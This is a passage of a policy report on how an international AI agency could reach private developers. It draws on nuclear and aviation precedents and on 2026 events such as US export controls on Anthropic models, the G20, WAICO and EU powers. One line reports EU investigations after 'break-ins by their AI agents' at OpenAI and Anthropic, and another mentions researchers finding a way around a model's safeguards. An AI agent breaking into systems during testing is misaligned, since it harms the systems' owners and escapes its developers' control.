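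Operators around the world copied the idea after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, and nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant belongs to it. WANO sends teams of engineers to review plants and keeps their reports confidential. But no worldwide regulator or insurer backs it, so whether an operator acts on its findings depends heavily on the operator's management and national regulator.

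The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would resemble WANO more than INPO, since no government would supervise it or act on its findings. Its members would also have less reason than nuclear utilities to be frank with each other. Most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so one could help another without losing customers, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same customers. An insurer that charged companies more after a bad review would help, but only if they needed its insurance.

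### The suppliers outside the system

Inspections of licensed plants did not stop a private trade in nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment company that later built the plant in New Mexico. He took centrifuge designs home and helped Pakistan build its bomb. He then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of businessmen and workshops in countries including Switzerland, Turkey, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

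The network divided the work so that few suppliers had to handle anything obviously nuclear. A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya and said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Western governments seized the parts in October 2003 on their way to Libya. The company held no nuclear material, so inspectors had no material balance to check.

The Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports, borders and sensitive materials. The Council used its power to bind all UN members, so the resolution applied without states having to sign it. But it deals with companies only through national law, and it created a committee to review progress rather than an inspectorate. Malaysia did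 not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010, six years after the resolution.

An AI agency that inspected only the well-known developers would have a similar gap. A chip smuggler, or a thief who stole a model's weights, would probably never meet an inspector. Stealing weights could be more serious than Khan's theft, because Pakistan needed years to turn the designs he took into working machines, whereas stolen weights are ready to run on suitable chips. A resolution like 1540 could require every state to punish such theft and to make developers protect their weights, but any permanent member of the Security Council could veto it, including the United States and China.

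### What could work for AI

The legal route from treaty to company could work for AI with little change, since private ownership did not keep inspectors out of American power stations and fuel factories. But AI lacks the fourth step, the licence, because American federal law does not require one to train a frontier model. The government would therefore have no licence to amend if a company refused an inspection.

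Part of the accounting could work too, if inspectors counted chip use instead of copies of a model. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which could serve as AI's "significant quantity". A data centre with 100,000 such chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so a hidden run of that size would use about 8 per cent of them. To detect it, inspectors would need a margin of error smaller than 8 per cent, after allowing for repairs and idle periods. If the company spread the run over five such centres, it would use only 1.6 per cent of each centre's chip-hours.

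The incentives are harder to reproduce, because states created the nuclear industry, while private capital built AI. Nuclear companies accepted a licence to enter a business the government controlled. AI companies are already in business, buy their chips from other companies and mostly release models without needing permission. A licence would take away a freedom they now have, so they have more reason to fight it than nuclear companies did. Governments could make AI companies somewhat more dependent on them by controlling chips, as Belfield proposes, or by attaching conditions to public contracts and permits for new data centres.

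Hatz (2025) argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, that differences between the two fields can themselves be instructive. This difference suggests that the German and Japanese nuclear industries of 1967 are a closer precedent than the early American industry. Companies in both countries already had nuclear businesses to protect. Their governments voiced the industry's fears about lost secrets and unfair competition, won concessions on both, and then bound the companies by law to accept safeguards. AI companies have similar worries. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their safety policies with competitors in mind, so they might resist inspections less if their rivals had to accept them too.

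An offer like Johnson's would help only if it covered a company's main rivals, which for American AI companies include Chinese ones. The nuclear precedent is mildly encouraging, because all five of the treaty's nuclear-armed states eventually made voluntary agreements with the IAEA. Under these agreements, the United States and China have let international inspectors into civil nuclear plants, though the treaty did not require it and each country chose which of its plants were eligible.

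## How aviation rules reach airlines and manufacturers

Foreign governments have more direct power over private airlines than over private nuclear operators, because a nuclear plant stays in one country while an airliner may land in three countries in a day, and each of them can turn it away. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the safety standards, cannot fine or ground an airline, but airlines follow its standards nearly everywhere because they need permission to land.

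### The Chicago Convention

Delegates from 52 countries negotiated the Chicago Convention in late 1944, and 193 states now belong to it, according to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies the company sought from outside experts to draw lessons for AI. The treaty, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953), begins by recognizing each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. Under Article 6, an airline needs another country's permission to run a scheduled service there.

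The state where an aircraft is registered certifies that it is airworthy and licenses its crew. Other ICAO members must recognise those certificates and licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A Thai pilot can therefore land a Thai aircraft in Tokyo on a Thai licence.

Specialists write most of the standards that states adopt. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, which has 19 members nominated by states, passes a subject to one of 17 technical panels, where industry experts work out the details. Two thirds of ICAO's 36-state Council must approve the proposed standard. It then takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's member states object. Each state writes it into national law and applies it to its own airlines.

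A state that cannot or will not follow a standard may notify ICAO of a "difference". Panama's delegation recorded in 1944 that it understood the technical annexes to be "recommendations only". Albisinni (2022), in a study of ICAO's safety rules, describes the standards as highly effective for rules that are not formally binding. One reason is that differences can restrict flying abroad. If an aircraft or pilot falls short of a standard, the certificate must list the shortfall, and the aircraft or pilot may fly abroad only with the permission of each country entered.

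ICAO audits governments, not airlines. By the start of 2025, it had carried out audit work in 187 member states. When a state lets a company operate below the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and then marks the state with a red flag on its website.

That is nearly all ICAO can do. UN News' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* explains that it has no power to shut down routes or condemn an airline for poor safety. The one exception is that the Convention requires members to close their airspace to an airline if the Council finds that it is defying the final ruling in a dispute between states. But states rarely take disputes to ICAO, and usually settle before the Council decides.

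### Where the force comes from

The penalties are imposed by countries whose markets airlines want to serve. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. A team typically spends a week with the foreign regulator and works through a checklist based on ICAO's standards. The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets the standards in all eight areas, which include laws, staff, licensing and inspections, and in Category 2 if it fails in any of them.

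According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones or start new codeshares, in which an American airline sells seats on their flights under its own code. The FAA does not assess individual airlines, so these limits apply to all of the country's airlines, however careful each one is.

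Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. Its airlines kept their American routes, but their American partners had to stop selling tickets on Mexican flights under their own codes. When the FAA restored the top rating, it said it had lent experts to the Mexican regulator to help fix the problems.

Since 2006 the European Union has published a list of banned airlines, which can cover a single airline or every airline that a particular regulator certifies. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, let the national carrier Garuda and three others return in 2009, and lifted the rest of the ban in 2018. The European method is harsher than the American one because it can end existing flights, but it lets a well-run airline return before its government has finished reforming.

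Large markets can also pressure ICAO. The EU grew impatient with ICAO's slow progress on aircraft emissions and developed a trading scheme to cover foreign airlines. ICAO's members then agreed on a global offsetting scheme, although China and Russia refused to commit to its voluntary first phase. Governments can also use landing rights for purposes other than safety. In May 2021, EU leaders planned to ban Belarusian airlines after a Ryanair flight apparently had to land in Minsk and a journalist was taken off it. An AI company could reasonably fear that a government would use a safety licence in the same way.

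### Thailand from 2015 to 2025

Thailand went through the whole process, from ICAO's warning to the return of the top American rating.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | ICAO audits Thailand's aviation department and finds 33 significant safety concerns |
| March 2015 | Japan blocks new flights by Thai airlines |
| 18 June 2015 | ICAO publishes its red flag |
| 1 October 2015 | Thailand sets up a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT) |
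| 1 December 2015 | The FAA moves Thailand to Category 2 |
| 1 September 2017 | Thai airlines without a new certificate must stop flying abroad |
| 6 October 2017 | ICAO removes the red flag |
| 22 April 2025 | The FAA returns Thailand to Category 1 |

Thai airlines lost business before ICAO announced anything publicly. Gecker (2015), in *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety, bans on new flights*, cites a South Korean official who said ICAO made its decision on 20 March. But Thai Airways dated the first finding to 13 February, according to ch-aviation's *ICAO officially institutes an SSC against Thailand*. By 27 March, Japan had blocked new charter flights and changes to scheduled services, and South Korea was considering similar measures. Thai Airways expected to cancel about five charter flights planned for the April holidays.

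The restrictions hurt newcomers most. CAPA's *NokScoot and Thai AirAsia X set back by new ICAO-driven restrictions* reports that NokScoot, which had not yet launched its scheduled services, had to shelve its plans to fly to Japan and South Korea. Thai AirAsia X already flew to two Japanese cities and one South Korean city, so it lost only a planned third Japanese route and some extra capacity. A similar freeze on new AI models would probably favour companies that already had successful products.

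JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015) quotes ICAO's explanation that a red flag means the state is not supervising safety adequately, and does not necessarily indicate a fault in any airline. Foreign regulators still subjected Thai Airways to extra inspections, because they could no longer rely on the Thai regulator.

The American downgrade came later and seems to have mattered less. Phuketwan's *US Federal Aviation Administration Revises Thailand's Air Safety Rating* (2015) reports that it was announced on 1 December, and X-Ray Mag's *Thai airlines banned from opening new routes to the United States* (2015) reports that no Thai airline was then flying direct to the United States. Thailand had set up its new regulator two months earlier, so the American rating cannot have prompted that reform. ICAO's warning and the loss of routes to Japan are more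 likely causes. The EU also reviewed Thailand that December and left Thai airlines off its banned list.

CAAT's *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017) describes the reforms. Thailand brought in experts from a subsidiary of the British regulator, and French and Japanese officials helped with training and audits. In September 2016 CAAT began recertifying every Thai airline that wanted to fly abroad. Bangkok Airways passed first, in February 2017. Nine airlines had passed by 1 September, when the rest had to stop international flights. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins put their number at twelve. ICAO's standards now affected the airlines directly, because the Thai regulator could stop them from flying abroad.

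ICAO removed Thailand's red flag after nearly 28 months, when the country's safety oversight system was still far from fully in place. ICAO scores how fully a country has put such a system into effect, and Asian Aviation's *CAAT* gives Thailand 33.53 per cent in 2015 and only 41.11 per cent when the flag was removed. Thailand scored 88.03 per cent in a 2025 audit, according to a paper it presented to other Asian regulators (Thailand, 2026). Losing routes led Thailand to fix the most dangerous faults fairly quickly, but fixing the rest took years of ordinary administrative work.

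The FAA began a new assessment of Thailand in November 2024 and found 36 faults, which Thailand had corrected by March 2025 (CAAT, *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*, 2025). CAAT dates the new rating to 22 April, while Shepardson's *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) reports that the FAA announced it on 23 April. No airline was flying between Thailand and the United States at the time, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025). United Airlines resumed flights to Bangkok that October, but the restriction had never applied to it because it is an American carrier.

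### Why airlines wanted common rules

Without common standards, an airline flying from Bangkok to Tokyo might need one set of licences and inspections for Thailand and another for Japan. The Convention's 193 members form 18,528 pairs, and each pair might have to agree on whether to accept each other's certificates. Common minimum standards make most of those agreements unnecessary. As in nuclear power, one company's accident can also hurt its rivals.

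Governments and airlines could agree on safety matters such as how to build a flight recorder, but that agreement did not extend to the airlines' commercial interests. Countries still bargain, mostly in pairs, over which airlines may fly which routes, and the ICAO chapter in Microsoft's collection describes the result as arguably too protectionist. AI companies might similarly accept a common test for dangerous abilities while their governments continue to fight over markets and chips.

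Airlines founded an association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), in 1945. Its roughly 350 members carry more than 80 per cent of the world's air traffic. IATA takes part in ICAO's technical work as an observer, as do organisations of manufacturers, pilots and air traffic controllers. These observers can submit papers and argue for changes but cannot vote. The Convention also bars anyone with a financial interest in an international airline from representing a state on ICAO's Council. An AI agency could copy both rules if it wanted AI companies' knowledge without giving them ITU-style membership.

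IATA also audits airlines' safety, under a program it launched in 2003, and it later made passing the audit a condition of membership. Audits are normally repeated every two years. Airlines use the results when choosing codeshare partners, so they don't each have to inspect all the others. An airline that fails can lose its membership and perhaps some partners, but not its right to fly. Ryanair became Europe's largest airline without joining IATA. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could gain similar influence if business customers asked for its certificates, but a company with a popular model could do without them, as Ryanair does without IATA membership.

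### Liability for accidents

Airlines also wanted predictable rules on compensation, since passengers of a dozen nationalities might sue after one crash. Under the Warsaw Convention of 1929, a passenger did not have to prove that the airline was at fault. In return, the treaty capped what the airline normally had to pay for a death at 125,000 gold francs, or about $8,300. The cap protected a young industry in which a single disaster could have bankrupted an airline.

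The cap came to seem indefensibly low, and in 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The next year, airlines working through IATA agreed to pay up to $75,000 per passenger on flights to or from the country, and the United States withdrew its notice. In the 1990s many airlines voluntarily gave up the cap. The Montreal Convention of 1999 then put a similar arrangement into law. An airline must now pay proven damages up to roughly $200,000 per passenger even if it did nothing wrong. Damages above that amount are not capped, but the airline can avoid paying them by proving that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame.

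In this case a voluntary commitment did lead to a binding rule, after the country with the largest market had threatened to leave the treaty. The history also suggests that if governments capped AI companies' liability, they could remove the cap once the industry could afford insurance. But the Warsaw and Montreal conventions protect passengers, who have a contract with the airline. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would be more like people on the ground who are hit by a falling aircraft, and far fewer countries have joined the treaty that covers them, signed in Rome in 1952.

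### The Boeing 737 MAX

Mutual recognition works only if the regulator that issues a certificate understands what it is certifying. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. In 2009 Boeing began choosing and managing these employees itself. They did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017.

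Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know how powerful the final version was, and the pilots' manuals did not cover the software. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

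A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that delegation had created conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. By then, Congress had given the FAA the power to individually approve the employees who act for it and had made it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with their work.

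Crashes killed very few passengers on American airlines in the decade before 2019, even though manufacturers' employees did a great deal of the certification work, so delegation is not always disastrous. AI regulators will probably have to delegate too, but the Boeing case is a serious warning about embedded evaluators and a standards body run by the companies. An evaluator whose pay or career depends on OpenAI may face the same pressure as Boeing's engineers, and a foreign government that accepts the resulting certificate will not see that pressure.

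Foreign regulators did provide a check in this case, though only after the second crash. ICAO had no power to ground the MAX, but China grounded it on 11 March 2019 and the EU followed on 12 March, when the FAA was still saying it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft the next day. European officials then did their own review instead of relying on the American one, and let the MAX return in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

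### What could replace landing rights for AI

Companies can offer AI models online without needing landing rights, so governments would have to create an equivalent. The closest is a market licence. A company would need one before selling a frontier model in the country, and could get it only if its home regulator met the agency's standards. This would apply jurisdictional certification, which borrows from the aviation regime, to individual products.

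Such pressure has worked in Italy. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. These changes were easy to make, so we can't infer from them that OpenAI would delay a model to keep the Italian market.

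The authority had less success with DeepSeek in January 2025. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. But unlike a banned airline's aircraft, DeepSeek's open models remained available, because anyone could still download them and run them elsewhere.

The American codeshare rule suggests a way to make a licence harder to evade. A country could bar its own software companies, banks and hospitals from building an unlicensed foreign model into their services, since they have offices and assets in its jurisdiction even if the developer does not.

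Governments could also copy the Category 2 freeze by letting a company go on selling its existing models but not new ones. Hospitals and banks would keep the systems they already used, so the penalty would be less disruptive than a complete ban, and companies would have more reason to believe that governments would impose it. A freeze would also hurt an AI company sooner than an airline, because a frontier model starts to become outdated within months, while Thai Airways could fly the same route for ten years.

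A government could also forbid data centres in its territory to run uncertified models. Serving a frontier model to millions of people takes a great many chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. A ban would be powerful in the United States, which has more large data centres than any other country, but Thailand could do little about a model running in Virginia. Google owns its data centres, so no outside cloud company could refuse it service. Cloud companies also have a financial interest in the developers, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic.

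Governments could act fastest through procurement. A health ministry can require a certificate in its next contract, often without a new law, much as airlines ask for IATA's audit before they agree to a codeshare. If several governments bought on the same terms, a company would find it hard to ignore them. But those terms would not cover sales to private customers, and a defence ministry might waive the requirement if the best model lacked a certificate.

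Market licences backed by a rule for local business partners look like the best substitute, and governments could start with procurement. Foreign governments would have to require the licences, because the largest American AI companies do not need anyone's permission to reach customers at home. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is encouraging, since China and Europe acted against a major American manufacturer while the American regulator still defended the aircraft. But most airlines had other aircraft to fly, whereas a hospital that had built its records system around one company's model could not switch quickly. A government that wanted the option of banning a model would therefore need to make sure its public services had an alternative ready.

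## Whether the companies' home governments would allow or require them to join

In June 2026, an American government order caused customers worldwide to lose access to two of Anthropic's frontier models within hours. Anthropic objected but obeyed. A home government with that much power could require an unwilling company to give an international agency access, or forbid a willing company from doing so. At present, the American government seems more likely to forbid access than to require it.

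### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or to provide them to any foreign person anywhere. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

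Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, although Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown.

The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the directive was necessary. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. David Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

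Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. He cited section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter went beyond those countries and also covered Canadians and Germans.

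Lawyers disagree about whether this was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, because a customer who types a question receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad was not an export. The government's best reply is probably that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on many answers.

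An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from needing a licence for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by the German broadcaster DW, he said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for American organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

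American developers need no licence to train a frontier model, but in June the government imposed an export licence requirement in one afternoon and then removed it in exchange for promises. An administration that wanted to join an AI agency could use the same method to make inspection a condition of selling abroad. Other companies would notice. On the day Commerce Secretary Lutnick granted his first exemptions, another developer said it was limiting its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

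The same power could also keep inspectors out, because an international inspector working in San Francisco would usually be a foreign person. Anthropic had let Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but under the June letter it would have needed a licence to let the institute's British staff continue.

Export controls also apply more clearly to inspectors' access than to customers' access. Rozenshtein considers model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, since they are the technology itself. An inspector who examined weights or training code would receive far more than a customer does. The deeper the access an agency wanted, the more easily the US government could block it, even if the company was happy to give it.

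Anthropic does not object to this kind of power in principle. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if independent assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. He had reason to worry about favouritism, because in March, as Rasser recounts, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk when the company tried to restrict what customers could do with its models. Rasser proposes a permanent review agency with its own legal powers, whose findings allied countries could recognise. An international agency would find it much easier to work with such a body than with a government that acts through letters from the Commerce Secretary.

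### What Washington wants from other governments

An administration can control its own companies strictly and still oppose international rules. On 1 September a White House official said the United States would press the other members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were attending that week's meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina and Elon Musk was joining by video. Canada had signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust.

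The next day the ministers agreed on a statement (G20, 2026) that urged each member to write its own policies on emerging technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing them, though members could still take part in international discussions. The ministers repeated this sentence in *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). They also affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best met their needs. Lutnick called the agreement "a historic moment of unity" in *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (US Department of Commerce, 2026).

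The ministers' statement does not rule out a new international body, so it gives Washington less than it had asked for. National sovereignty does not prevent a country from joining such a body either. States used their sovereignty when they signed agreements accepting IAEA safeguards. Within three weeks of the statement, the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Union, all G20 members, had signed a call to consider a new body for AI, so they evidently did not think the ministers had ruled one out.

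The wording still helps the United States, which can quote an agreed text whenever somebody proposes an agency. President Trump went further in his UN speech on 22 September, rejecting global regulation of AI altogether. The G20's leaders are due to meet in Miami in December. RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) reported on 4 December that members still disagreed about several parts of the draft declaration, so the leaders may not repeat their ministers' language.

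None of this legally prevents an American company from attending an agency's meetings or helping to write its tests. Altman went to North Carolina as a guest of a government that opposed new oversight bodies, and three weeks later he asked the Security Council for common standards that countries could verify. The American position matters much more for inspections and binding decisions. A treaty would need the support of two thirds of the Senate, and Congress would probably also have to pass a law applying it to companies, so even a president who favoured an agency could struggle to make OpenAI submit to it.

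### China's organisation and China's companies

China joined the consensus in North Carolina but wants a larger role for the UN. According to the Chinese business news report *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (Yicai, 2026), Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua told the meeting that the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards and that industry should play its part. He also repeated President Xi Jinping's call for an early global framework with broad support.

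China has been setting up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. No major Western democracy is a member.

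According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, WAICO is meant to have a council of members that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers and set up working groups. SESEC mentions no seats for companies. WAICO's priorities are to help developing countries use AI, to match countries that need the technology with suppliers, and to support the UN's work.

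WAICO would therefore mainly ask Chinese companies to contribute, for example by providing open models, teaching on training courses or joining projects in member countries. Xi has promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. For DeepSeek or Moonshot, taking part looks more like a way to find customers than a form of oversight, and so far there is no sign that WAICO would inspect a company or delay a model's release.

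This could change, since the organisation is still choosing its leaders. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), notes that little is known about how it will work or who will fund it. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese models than through documents. She adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to misuse than comparable Western ones, so WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing. If its members bought only models that had passed a common test, Chinese developers would have a strong reason to pass it.

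Beijing could certainly compel its companies to cooperate with an agency. It made Baidu wait for a security assessment and made Meta give up Manus. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a conference in Shanghai, says that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Chinese frontier companies generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules. If Beijing accepted foreign inspectors, DeepSeek's opinion of them would matter very little.

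It is less clear that Beijing wants inspectors to look for the dangers that worry Western governments. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese regulators worry mainly about political content and information security, and much less about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. But several people at the conference, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the IAEA, perhaps linked to the UN. This is encouraging, though conversations at a conference are not government policy, and accepting a shared standard is a smaller commitment than accepting inspections. The same people doubted that the United States would keep an agreement.

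China may also copy the American controls. In July, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. They also reported that the authorities had earlier met with companies about restricting foreign access to their most capable models, including some not yet released. The heads of Chinese AI companies said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models. If China adopted these controls, foreign inspectors would face the same barrier at Chinese companies such as DeepSeek as at American ones.

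Open models would be easier for an agency to inspect. Anyone can download DeepSeek's published models, so the agency could test them without permission from the company or from Beijing. It could also examine the weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models. But the agency would be testing each model after its release, when nobody could recall the copies, and it would learn little about the company's next model.

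### What Brussels can order

The European Union can regulate AI companies based elsewhere. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the largest fine would be €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Exclusion from the EU market can cost more than a fine. If the same company earned 10 per cent of its revenue in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it €4 billion in sales, though it would also save the cost of serving those customers.

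The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps before the end of the month, after the break-ins by their AI agents. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models.

Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market but could not punish a company for testing it carelessly in California. This gap would be serious because an agent can do damage long before its developer sells it. An agency that relied on European law would have the same gap.

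European and American law could also conflict. Suppose the European Commission demanded access to a model's weights and the US government required a licence before any foreign person could see them. The company might then have to choose between a European fine and an American penalty. Because most of its staff, offices and computers are in the United States, it would probably obey the US government and withdraw the model from Europe.

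The American government can also put pressure on the European Union. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American technology companies. European countries export cars, medicines and machinery to the United States, so they could lose much more in such a dispute than access to AI chatbots.

### The Nordic call and the Manchester Compact

Other governments have begun to organise without the two largest AI powers. On 22 September, the day of Trump's speech, the Dutch government published a call, led by Finland and Norway, for control of frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*) reports that the European Commission signed it, along with leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. By October more than 30 countries had joined,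 but the United States and China had not.

Besides compulsory testing before release, the signatories ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance, and call governments together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. Its power to verify compliance would make it much more like the IAEA than Altman's forum or the agency Chesterman and Hall propose would be. But the signatories ask members only to consider the body, and the call does not commit any signatory to pass a law.

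Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing from the first list. Britain has proposed its own "Manchester Compact" for its G20 presidency in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, says Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also cites the expertise of the AI Security Institute.

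Burnham promised to reassure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach. This may help to keep the United States in the talks, but the G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could remove anything that resembled an inspectorate. Britain would then have to accept a text as mild as the North Carolina statement, which all the members agreed to, or take a stronger one to a smaller group.

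Britain has legal power over one frontier company, Google DeepMind, even though it is not one of the two AI superpowers. British law governs the company's London headquarters and the staff who work there, so Parliament could require it to admit inspectors without American consent. Google might respond by moving its most sensitive work to California. Britain has so far preferred to keep the AI companies' goodwill, and its AI Security Institute still depends on them for access.

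### When companies may not agree to slow down

A home government can also stop companies from cooperating with each other. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in the United States. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development.

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. An agreement among rivals to hold back products is especially risky, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

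The subscribers will probably find it hard to prove their case. They need to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements don't necessarily amount to one. Since 1961 the courts have also protected companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would limit competition. OpenAI and Anthropic also both released new models four days after the suit, which is evidence against a conspiracy to slow down.

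But even a weak lawsuit can make lawyers cautious. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of work. Companies can share a method for testing whether a model helps to make weapons without much legal risk, but a promise by three rivals to delay their next models by six weeks would be riskier. Anthropic avoided the problem in November by delaying its own model alone.

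Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce that month opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for shared tests and incident reports. It would be less reassuring to companies that wanted to slow down together, because it does not bind courts in private lawsuits.

The home government could remove the antitrust obstacle by giving the agency's decisions the force of law. Each company would then be obeying a legal order, so the companies would not need to agree with one another. If the agency only recommended a delay, they would still be at legal risk, because a court might treat their joint acceptance as an agreement. Governments can also grant exemptions. In 1946, for example, the US government gave the airlines in IATA immunity from antitrust law so that they could set international fares together.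 But it did so for an industry it wanted to promote, under a treaty it had signed.

### What a coalition could do alone

Governments outside the United States and China could get some kinds of participation from AI companies without help from either country. The table shows what they could get from an American company.

| What the agency wants | How Washington could stop it | What a coalition could get anyway |
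|---|---|---|
| Attendance and pledges | Mainly by informal pressure | Probably both, since companies have often given them freely |
| Tests of a model on sale | By requiring a licence for foreign testers | Tests through ordinary accounts while the model is available; deeper tests as a condition of sale |
| Access to unreleased models and training | By the same licence, on firmer legal ground | Very little, except for work done in member countries |
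| A delayed release | By putting pressure on the coalition's governments | A delay in members' own markets, but not in the United States |

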